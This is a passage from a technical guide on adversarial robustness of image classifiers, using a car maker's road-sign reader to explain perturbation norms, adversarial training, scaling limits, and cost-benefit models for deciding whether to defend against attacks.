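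But the factor depends on the model's weights. Risse and colleagues built two linear classifiers that distinguish two kinds of 16 × 16 pixel pictures. One relies on a single pixel and the other on all 256. Both classify every unaltered picture correctly and fail at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1, so their ℓ∞ curves are identical. Under the ℓ1 norm, the first fails at 1 and the second only at 256, so a model's ℓ1 robustness can't be calculated from its ℓ∞ curve alone.

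For neural networks, even the shape of the robustness curve changes with the norm. Göpfert and colleagues show this with a classifier whose boundary is a parabola and test points that all lie at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it. The ℓ2 curve jumps from 0% to 100% at that distance, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb gradually because the points' distances from the boundary vary under those norms.

In experiments, robustness carries over between norms better than the guarantees suggest. On MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that for two of three training methods, networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had better ℓ2 curves than networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations. For the third method, KW, the two ℓ2 curves crossed at a perturbation size of about 1.2. They also estimated ℓ2 curves by rescaling the ℓ∞ curves by the average ratio between the two norms of the images. The estimate was almost perfect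 for one network, too high for another and too low for a third, so if a requirement mentions two norms, the supplier should measure both.

The car maker worries mainly about stickers. None of the three norms suits them, but the same procedure works, since Biggio and Roli let the horizontal axis stand for any measure of the attacker's strength. The car maker can measure a sticker by the share of the sign's face it covers, find the smallest sticker that causes a misreading for each test sign, and sort the results. Published attacks that change as few pixels as possible are only a starting point, because they may scatter those pixels across the picture, while a sticker has to be in one piece.

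## Training a model to the chosen budget

If the sign reader fails its test at 4/255, the car maker has to train it differently. The usual method is adversarial training: an attack alters each training picture so that the network tends to misread it, and the network then learns from the altered picture. Training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

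Here S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, L is the error of the network f_θ on the altered picture x + δ with the correct label y, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the error, and the defender chooses θ to minimise the average of that maximum.

### The algorithm and its cost

Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a gradient attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a record-setting CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with ten attack steps of 2/255 each. With these settings, one round of adversarial training goes as follows:

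1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. For every pixel value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and move it by 2/255 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce its error on the altered pictures.

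If a pixel has the value 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. The attack starts at a random value in that range, such as 103. If the error keeps rising as the pixel gets brighter, the attack raises the value to 105, 107 and then 109, which step 3 corrects to 108. Every round of training needs new perturbations, because those that fooled the network before its last adjustment may no longer work.

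An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass, and each attack step adds one more of each. By this count, training with ten attack steps takes eleven times as much compute. Bartoldson and colleagues give the factor as nine, probably because the attack doesn't require gradients for the network's parameters.

Adversarial training is practical for a small network but takes much more compute for a large one. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in a little over seven hours on one graphics processor. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a large network took more than 16 days on four graphics processors.

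Training with a single attack step takes much less computation, but the network may learn to resist the one-step attack while stronger attacks still break it completely, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At the smallest of four budgets, a one-step method reached a robust accuracy of 22.7%, against 23.8% for ten-step training. At the largest, ten-step training reached 4.1%, but the one-step method fell to zero. A supplier who uses one-step training to save money must test the model with a many-step attack.

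### Weighting clean against robust accuracy

Plain adversarial training uses only altered pictures. A popular variant called TRADES also uses the originals and has a setting, β, for the balance between them. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the error on the original picture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the network's probabilities change when the attacker alters the picture.

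Suppose a network that must tell two signs apart gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the original picture and 60% under attack. The first term is then 0.11 and the KL term is 0.23. A more cautious network gives 75% in both cases, so its terms are 0.29 and 0. With β = 0.5, the first network has the lower total, 0.22 against 0.29. With β = 5, its total rises to 1.24 while the cautious network's stays at 0.29, so training moves the model toward the cautious predictions. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5, but the car maker should try several values and plot clean against robust accuracy for each.

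Every new value of β requires another training run. A cheaper way to adjust the balance is to combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one, for example by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. Suppose both see a 30 sign and the only alternative is 80. They give the correct answer these probabilities (invented figures):

| Picture | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier | Average, equal weights | Average, 87% weight on robust |
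|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 45% | 72% | 52% |
| Attacked | 1% | 60% | 31% | 52% |

Each classifier gets one of the two pictures wrong, and so does their equal average, but the last combination gets both right. This works only for a narrow range of weights in this example, and a tester has to attack the combination as a whole.

Some evidence supports the approach. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with that of ordinary models. Of the 98 CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ norm, MixedNUTS had the best clean accuracy at 95.2%, 4.3 percentage points below the best ordinary model. It combines a robust and a non-robust classifier, which is a drawback for a car because both networks have to run on every picture.

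### Which perturbations to train on

In the April 2020 first version of their paper on comparing classifiers, Risse and colleagues recommended training against ℓ∞ perturbations because this also gives good ℓ2 robustness. Their MNIST results supported this, with KW the only exception. On CIFAR-10, they used a method that combines adversarial training with a penalty for decision boundaries close to the data, and the network trained for the ℓ∞ norm had better curves under both norms than the one trained for the ℓ2 norm.

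This evidence is weaker than it looks. The networks had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, far fewer than networks on today's leaderboards have. The CIFAR-10 comparison was also uneven, because the winning ℓ∞ network had trained at 2/255 and the ℓ2 network at 0.1. A perturbation that changes every value by 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of 0.43, more than four times the ℓ2 network's budget.

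Results for larger networks suggest the opposite. Addepalli and colleagues tested a 34-layer network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Its robust accuracy was 56.2% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 60.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The 20 models on the leaderboard for that ℓ2 budget average 76.4%, according to Bunzel. Extra training data or larger networks may explain some of the difference, but the network's ℓ∞ accuracy was above the ℓ∞ leaderboard's average of 53.4%. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing tool, reports that the worst-case gap between norms averaged 23.5 points across ten models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

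Training for the ℓ∞ norm gives substantial ℓ2 robustness, but a supplier who needs the best ℓ2 result should train for ℓ2. If the requirement covers both norms, the obvious method is to attack each training image under both and train on the more harmful perturbation, which roughly doubles the computation needed for the attacks. However, in CIFAR-10 experiments by Risse and colleagues, a network trained with one method designed for several norms did worse under both norms than the network trained only for ℓ∞.

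Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, wrote out the algorithm for any set of permitted changes, not just those defined by a norm, as long as an altered picture can be moved back into the set. They applied it to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness an attacker moves and how far. Moving 10% of a picture's brightness by one pixel reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. A model trained for certified ℓ∞ robustness fell only from 66% to 61%, so some of its robustness carried over. A model trained against these particular changes was more accurate, at 80.7% on unaltered pictures and 76% under attack.

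For the car maker, this is a reason to train on stickers directly. In step 3, the attack would discard every change outside the sticker instead of limiting each pixel to a small range. It should also vary the sticker's position and lighting, because the car's camera records the sign from many angles and in different weather. A sign reader trained only at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 may resist stickers somewhat better than an ordinary one, but this needs to be tested.

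### Training at, above or across a range of budgets

A supplier might train at a larger budget than the requirement demands, to be on the safe side. Addepalli and colleagues show what this can cost on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and ℓ∞ perturbations:

| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
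| Plain adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |

For a requirement at 8/255, training at 16/255 was worse in every respect, and two other methods showed the same pattern. Plain adversarial training gained robustness at 16/255, but TRADES lost robustness even at that budget. These figures cover only a doubling of the budget, so a model that must withstand 4/255 might still benefit from training at 5/255. The supplier can find out by training at both budgets and comparing the results at 4/255.

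Training at a large budget causes problems because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels. In an example from Addepalli and colleagues, a photograph of a frog looks partly like a deer after a perturbation of 16/255, but the network is still trained to label it "frog". It learns to ignore features that distinguish real deer from real frogs. Low-contrast pictures seem to stop matching their labels at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones, which matters for signs in fog or at dusk.

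Their own method trains in the usual way up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of perturbation. The first kind uses a learned measure of visual similarity to keep the picture looking like the original, and the network is trained to keep its answer. The second kind may change what the picture shows, so the network is trained towards a blend of its answers to the original and to an even more strongly altered picture. The resulting 18-layer network reached 80.2% clean accuracy and 50.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, so it avoided the losses in the table.

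At 16/255, however, the new method reached only 22.7%, compared with 26.7% for plain training at that budget. Addepalli and colleagues would object that this gradient attack often changes what a picture shows, so a wrong answer isn't really an error. Against a random search, which tends to leave the subject recognisable, the two networks were nearly equal, at 31.2% and 32.3%. The new method's clean accuracy was 15 points higher, so it is the better choice for most uses.

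The budget can also grow during training. Addepalli and colleagues keep it at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training, then raise it steadily, which makes training more stable. Whatever the schedule, a sharp bend in the robustness curve just past the final training budget is a sign that the network has overfitted to that budget.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Another way to reach a larger budget is to start from a network that is already robust at a smaller one. Addepalli and colleagues tested an earlier method that takes a network trained at 8/255 and trains it for just five more passes through the data at 16/255. The extra training did little harm to clean accuracy, which stayed at 80.7%, but it brought little benefit at the larger budget, where robust accuracy was only 17.8%.

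Starting from an ordinary pretrained network is also common. *S2O* (2026) takes image models pretrained on ImageNet and trains them adversarially for 40 passes through the data, compared with the 110 to 200 that Addepalli and colleagues used for networks without pretraining.

It is less clear how much starting from a robust model helps when that model was trained on a different kind of picture. The car maker can test this easily, because RobustBench offers the models on its leaderboard for download. The company could continue training a robust ImageNet model and an ordinary one on its signs, for the same number of passes, and compare their curves.

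### What training can deliver now

As of July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, by Amini and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), from a month earlier, still ranks the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues first, although its robust accuracy is lower, at 73.7%. Averages over all the models on each leaderboard are much lower:

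| Benchmark | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The ten most robust ImageNet models have an average clean accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model.

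The last column is the fairest measure of how much clean accuracy is lost to robustness, but it is approximate. About half of the comparisons use a related network because Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact one. The average also includes many older models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ norm reach a clean accuracy of 93.7%, only about two points below the 96% typical of the ordinary networks in the comparison. Some of them needed enormous amounts of synthetic training data to reach that accuracy, so a company with less data should expect a larger loss.

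The loss of ordinary accuracy also varies between tasks. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, trained networks on five datasets of small medical images at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Robust training lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 12 points and raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 57% and 74%.

Robust training mostly helped with blur, noise and similar image faults too, though not on chest X-rays. On retinal scans with such faults, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. Training the ordinary networks on faulty images might have helped as much with fewer resources, but Mouton and colleagues didn't try it.

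SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is probably the closest published comparison for road signs. An 18-layer network trained with the method of Addepalli and colleagues reached 94.6% clean accuracy and 78.0% robust accuracy on it at a budget of 4/255. The car maker's example requirement is 95% clean and 70% robust accuracy at the same budget, so it looks realistic. But SVHN has only ten classes, and telling 43 signs apart may be harder.

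### How much further scale can take it

Two studies tried to predict how far larger networks and more computing power could raise robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying their size, the number of attack steps, the form of the loss and whether they used a million synthetic pictures. They took the best robust accuracy at each level of computing power and fitted a curve:

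robust accuracy = C · (computing power)^0.01.

Ten times the computing power multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, so a model at 60% would rise to 61.4%. The exponent is too coarsely rounded for long-range forecasts. The study also used little synthetic data by later standards, and its best network reached only 60.1%, when others had already reached 71%. Buyers may also be unable to reproduce published results. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one with what they believed to be the same settings, they got 59.9% instead of 63.6%.

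Bartoldson and colleagues, working at about the same time, varied the data much more widely. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of different quality, then fitted

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, while E remains however large both become. Better synthetic pictures reduce both B and E.

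According to this formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate, and the previous record holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, while the old one, with 267 million parameters and the same computing power for training, reached 70.7%. Halving the size of a well-balanced network requires only about 10% more computing power in training. The smaller size is useful for a sign reader, which has to run on a car's computer.

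With a larger network and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues then reached a record 73.7%. But the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record run used. The record has since risen by only 1.6 points, and the newest model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, which fits the prediction of slow growth.

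To find out why accuracy should level off near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to name what each one showed. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. Most of these showed nothing clearly, but in 39% the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

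If people would get all the remaining 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy is 90.5%, very close to the predicted limit. The match is suggestive, but the sample was only three people from the research team, and nobody checked the remaining pictures. The attack was also aimed at the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered their score further.

Even so, the study shows that 8/255 is a less safe budget for CIFAR-10 than the distances between classes suggest. Half the smallest distance is about 27/255, but at 8/255 an attack on a robust network changed at least 7% of the test pictures so much that people would no longer give them their original labels. A model could therefore reach 95% robust accuracy at 8/255 only by giving some answers that people would call wrong.

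Leaving out the 727 invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The higher figure slightly overstates the model's robustness, because the researchers looked for invalid pictures only among its failures, and any among its successes are still counted as successes.

### Why robust learning needs more data

Networks can easily learn to be robust on their training images but have trouble with new ones, and more data helps. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained networks with certified robustness on subsets of CIFAR-10, using the same total compute for each. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Increasing compute alone helped much less.

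They explain the difficulty with a constructed example. Each input has many large features, all either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule determines the label from the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can get every label right by reading the tiny feature. But an attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule.

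With 26 large features, there are 67 million combinations, and each additional large feature doubles that number. A million training examples cover at most 1.5% of the combinations, and for the rest the classifier can only guess. Its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

Real pictures aren't as extreme, but Prach and Lampert found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the pictures into 3,072 components and ranked them by how much the pictures vary along each. Removing the top 512 left only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network still classified 85% of test pictures correctly. With only the top 16, which account for 72% of the variation, it classified 43% correctly. So faint patterns can be highly informative, but a small perturbation is enough to erase them.

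Mouton and colleagues showed that faint patterns are informative in medical pictures too. They altered each training picture slightly so that a network mistook it for a different, randomly chosen class, then gave it that class's label. To a person, every picture looked unchanged and most labels looked wrong. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 59% of unaltered tissue pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore such patterns, which explains why it loses clean accuracy and needs more examples of the patterns that remain.

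Synthetic pictures can supply many of these examples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on synthetic pictures, and it reached 71.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the previous record. A car maker that has millions of real pictures may not need synthetic ones, except for rare signs.

### If the requirement is out of reach

Suppose the best sign reader reaches a robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255, and the requirement is 70%. The car maker should first look at the failures. If people can't read some of the altered signs either, the requirement should exclude such pictures. The people who judge this should see a sample drawn from all the altered pictures, without being told which ones the sign reader got right.

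Next, the car maker can estimate whether more data would close the gap by training on a quarter, half and all of its pictures. If each doubling adds five points, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, going from 62% to 70% takes about three times as much data. If the last doubling added only one point, collecting more of the same pictures is unlikely to close the gap. A much larger network is even less promising, because it has to run in a car and the gains from computing power alone are small.

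The car maker can also narrow the conditions the requirement covers. If most failures come from low-contrast pictures taken at dusk, the requirement could cover only daylight, provided the car recognises dusk and stops relying on the reader then. Otherwise the test would leave out failures that still happen on the road.

Some of the protection can come from outside the network. The car could compare each reading with the speed limit on its map and show no limit if the two disagree. The whole system would then have to meet the requirement, and testers would have to attack all of it.

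The car maker should not lower the budget to 2/255 just because the reader passes there. Something about the attacker must also justify the smaller number. If 62% is the best anyone can achieve, the car maker should keep the budget and state that figure openly. Whether 62% is good enough depends on how often somebody will attack and how much harm a misread sign would do.

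## Weighing robustness against accuracy and attack frequency

Robust training usually makes the sign reader misread more unaltered signs, so it pays only if attacks are frequent or harmful enough.

### The break-even attack rate

Suppose the car maker can choose between two sign-reading models (the figures are invented). The ordinary model reads 99% of unaltered signs and 5% of attacked signs correctly. The robust model reads 95% and 70% correctly. Robust training then lowers clean accuracy by a = 4 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by b = 65 points.

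Let ρ be the attack rate, the share of inputs in use that an attacker has altered, and let an error under attack do k times as much harm as an ordinary error. Per 100 inputs, the robust reader makes a(1 − ρ) more errors on unaltered signs and avoids bρ errors on attacked ones, each of which counts k times. It is the better choice when kbρ > a(1 − ρ), which means

ρ > a / (a + kb).

For these two readers, the break-even attack rate is 4/69, or 5.8%, if all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as any other error, the rate drops to 0.6%.

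Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived this rule for k = 1 in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* and applied it to a CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Adversarial training had lowered the network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even rate at about 17%.

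The original accuracies give a slightly lower rate. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ordinary network classified 3.5% of the attacked pictures correctly and the robust one 45.8%, so b, the difference, is 42.3 and the break-even rate is 7.9/50.2, or 15.7%. This is probably a little high, because perturbations computed on a second ordinary network of the same design cut the first one's accuracy to 0.0%, so the direct attack must have missed some perturbations that work. Using 0.0% instead of 3.5% raises b to 45.8 and lowers the rate to 14.7%.

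The value of k matters far more than these corrections. Here is what the two networks would do with 20,000 pictures at an attack rate of 5%:

| | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 19,000 unaltered pictures | 912 | 2,413 |
| Errors on 1,000 attacked pictures | 965 | 542 |
| Total harm if k = 1 | 1,877 | 2,955 |
| Total harm if k = 10 | 10,562 | 7,833 |

With k = 10, the break-even rate for this pair is 1.8%.

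Today's robust models lose less accuracy and withstand more attacks than earlier ones. The next table compares the most robust model on each leaderboard with the best ordinary model, using accuracies from Bunzel. It assumes the ordinary model gets every attacked picture wrong, which is close to what testers find at these budgets.

| Benchmark | a | b | Break-even, k = 1 | Break-even, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
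| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 5.9 | 75.3 | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 4.0 | 87.3 | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 21.0 | 44.8 | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 12.2 | 62.1 | 16.4% | 1.9% |

A company should measure a against the model it would otherwise deploy, which may be much worse than the best in the world. The robust model in the ℓ2 row is 0.17 points more accurate than an ordinary network of similar design, so a company choosing between those two should take the robust one at any attack rate.

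The CIFAR-100 row also changes a great deal. WideResNet-28-10, a common ordinary network, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so a is only 5.6 and the break-even rate is 11%. Bunzel's comparison with a similar network gives a loss of 20.2 points, but that implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure listed for the same reference network on CIFAR-10. This looks like a mix-up between the two datasets. If so, the average CIFAR-100 loss of 17.5 points reported for similar networks is too high, and the 14.0 points for exact matches is safer to use.

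The attack rate can also determine how strongly to train for robustness. In a second example from Samsinger and colleagues, the defender chooses between an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and four robust versions trained with different settings. The ordinary network is best below an attack rate of about 10%, one robust version is best from there to about 30%, and another is best above that. The other two are never best. Higher running costs shift these thresholds. If the robust sign reader's extra computation were counted as half an error per 100 signs, its break-even rate for k = 1 would rise from 5.8% to 4.5/69, or 6.5%.

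For road signs the attack rate is surely far below any of these figures, so solving for k is more useful. If one sign in 100,000 is altered, the robust reader is the better choice only if misreading an altered sign is more than about 6,200 times as harmful as an ordinary misreading. The car maker would have to justify a ratio that high, but it is conceivable, because most ordinary misreadings do nothing worse than show a wrong number to a driver who ignores it, and an attacker may be trying to cause a crash.

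Nobody will know the attack rate precisely. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating losses from ranges of attack likelihood and impact. For choosing between two models, the average attack rate is often enough, because expected harm rises linearly with the rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. The average is 2.1%, well above the sign reader's break-even rate of 0.6% at k = 10, so the robust reader has the lower expected harm, even though its robustness will probably turn out to be unnecessary. The simulation is still useful for estimating how large losses could be in a bad year.

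### How attackers respond

The attack rate depends partly on the defence, but the analysis so far has treated it as independent. If a robust model discourages attackers, the company will measure very few attacks and may conclude that it never needed the robust model.

Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which both players choose at the same time. The defender deploys either the ordinary or the robust model, gains from correct answers and pays for wrong ones. The attacker can alter a share r of all inputs, and decides whether to do so. Each altered input costs the attacker c. A success brings a gain g, and a failure brings a penalty l. If attacks succeed with probability s, the attacker's expected profit per altered input is gs − l(1 − s) − c. Attacking therefore pays when

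s > (c + l) / (g + l).

With the accuracies of the original CIFAR-10 networks, s is 96.5% against the ordinary one and 54.2% against the robust one. There are then three cases, again with k = 1:

| Success rate the attacker needs | What the attacker does | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54.2% | Always attacks | Uses the robust model if r is above 15.7%, otherwise the ordinary one |
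| 54.2% to 96.5% | Attacks if the ordinary model is likely enough | Uses the ordinary model if r is below 15.7%, otherwise has no stable choice |
| Above 96.5% | Never attacks | Uses the ordinary model |

In an example of the unstable case, suppose an attack costs 1, a success brings 2 and a failure costs a further 2, so the attacker needs a 75% success rate to break even, and suppose r is 45%. If the defender uses the ordinary model, the attacker alters everything within reach, and the defender would do better with the robust model. Once the defender switches, attacking is no longer worthwhile, so the attacks stop and the ordinary model becomes the better choice again.

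In the only equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, both choose at random. The defender uses the ordinary model 49% of the time, which brings the average success rate to exactly 75% and leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking and not. The attacker alters 35% of the inputs within reach, or 15.7% of all inputs. This is the break-even rate, so the defender is indifferent between the two models. A larger prize for the attacker would not raise the attack rate here, but would make the defender use the robust model more often.

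Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria matter in practice, because a small change by one player pushes the other to an extreme. They expect real attackers to be in the first case and alter every input they can, because attacks are cheap and rarely punished. The decision then depends on r, which they suggest may be as low as 1%, so they conclude that a defender may rationally leave the model undefended even when somebody is attacking it all the time. This conclusion relies on their assumption that all errors are equally harmful. At an attack rate of 1%, the robust network is the better choice once an error under attack is about 18.5 times as harmful as an ordinary one. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, loosens several restrictions of earlier work.

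The car maker's situation also differs from the game in the order of moves. It can't switch models at random, because the model is inside cars that attackers can buy and examine. If attackers need a success rate of 75%, they won't attack a model they can see is robust. That model's accuracy is then 87.3% on all inputs, while the less robust model's is 95.2% minus 0.917 points for every percentage point of inputs attacked. The robust model is therefore more accurate overall if attackers could reach more than 8.6% of inputs, compared with a break-even rate of 15.7% without deterrence.

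*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that an attacker's gain need not match the defender's loss either. For a targeted attacker who needs the reader to misread a 30 as an 80, s is the probability of that specific mistake. A robust reader that often makes harmless mistakes could therefore deter this attacker better than its robust accuracy suggests.

### Averaging over the sizes of expected attacks

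A single value of b assumes that every attack uses the same budget. If attackers differ in how large a change they can make, the car maker can weight the robustness curve R(ε) by the share p(ε) of inputs at each budget:

expected error = ∫ R(ε) p(ε) dε.

Unaltered inputs count as attacks of size zero, so the break-even calculation for k = 1 is the special case with only two sizes.

The CIFAR-10 curves that Risse and colleagues measured for adversarial training and KW cross, so the weights determine which is better. If a share q of attacks stays at 1/255 and the rest reach 8/255, the robust errors at those two budgets favour adversarial training when

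0.38q + 0.92(1 − q) < 0.43q + 0.73(1 − q),

which requires q to exceed 0.19/0.24, or about 79%. Adversarial training gains only 5 points on each small attack and loses 19 on each large one, so it needs almost four small attacks for every large one. A third method, which combines adversarial training with a penalty for nearby decision boundaries, has errors of 0.42 and 0.84. It beats KW at 1/255 and adversarial training at 8/255, but no mixture of the two sizes makes it the best of the three.

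The weights should be based on the largest change each attacker could make, because R(ε) already assumes that the attacker uses the budget as well as possible. Records of past attacks can understate this limit. An attacker who could change pixels by 8/255 may have stopped at 1/255 because that was enough to fool the old model, and would go further against a more robust one.

### Expected Viable Performance

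An average over attack sizes can favour a model because it is slightly more accurate than its rivals under very large attacks, even if none of them is accurate enough to use. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, avoid this by setting a minimum accuracy τ below which nobody would use the model. Their example is a program that reads handwriting on letters. If an error rate above 5% would cost the business more than the program saves in labour, then τ is 95%, and 80% accuracy is no more useful than 60%.

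Expected Viable Performance (EVP) is the area under the accuracy curve from zero up to the perturbation budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. Accuracy at larger budgets counts as zero. All perturbation sizes have equal weight by default, but a user who knows which sizes are likely can weight them accordingly.

Take two sign readers with these invented accuracies:

| Budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
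|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 96% | 86% | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Reader B | 84% | 76% | 68% | 60% | 52% |

If accuracy changes steadily between these points, the averages from 0 to 8/255 are as follows:

| Minimum usable accuracy | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| 50% | 52.3% | 68.0% |
| 70% | 42.3% | 33.7% |

Reader B is ahead until the minimum is high enough to exclude most of its curve. McCoppin and colleagues found the same effect in CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary network had the highest EVP when the minimum was above about 95%, a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 was best between 85% and 95%, and networks trained at larger budgets did better at lower minimums.

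They want the minimum to come from the costs and benefits of the application, but also suggest defaults for people who have no figure of their own. For C classes the default is

τ = 1/C + 0.5 · √((1/C)(1 − 1/C)),

which gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. For 43 road signs it is about 10%. This shows only that a model does noticeably better than guessing, and no car maker could use a reader that is wrong nine times out of ten.

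EVP also suits noise and weather better than rare attacks. A minimum applied to robust accuracy makes sense if every input is perturbed, such as when a whole fleet drives through fog. If one sign in a thousand is altered, a sign reader with 96% clean and 40% robust accuracy is still right 95.9% of the time. Under EVP with a minimum of 70%, it gets no credit at that budget, although it reads two in five altered signs correctly. For attacks, the car maker should apply the minimum to overall accuracy and set a separate limit on dangerous errors.

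### From an operational profile to a failure probability

Signs also differ in how often cars meet them. An operational profile is a probability distribution that describes how people will use a piece of software, in this case how likely each kind of picture is to come next. Suppose the car maker has measured its reader's error under ordinary variation in three conditions (invented figures):

| Condition | Share of signs met | Error | Contribution |
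|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| Rain | 15% | 2% | 0.3 points |
| Dusk | 5% | 12% | 0.6 points |

The probability of misreading the next sign is 1.3%, and nearly half of it comes from dusk.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, do this with much smaller pieces:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
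2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell, using data from operation. These data don't need labels.
3. Draw random inputs from each cell and measure the share that the model misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's error by its probability and add up the results.

The first test used points in a square, where the closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the square could be divided into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. The estimated failure probability was 0.49%, higher than the average error of 0.30% over the cells, because inputs were most common near the border between the classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

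The reported upper confidence limit is 0.4899%, hardly above the estimate of 0.4891%. It seems to come from adding 1.96 times the variance to the estimate, but the formula requires the standard deviation. If the reported variance is correct, the limit should be about 0.88%.

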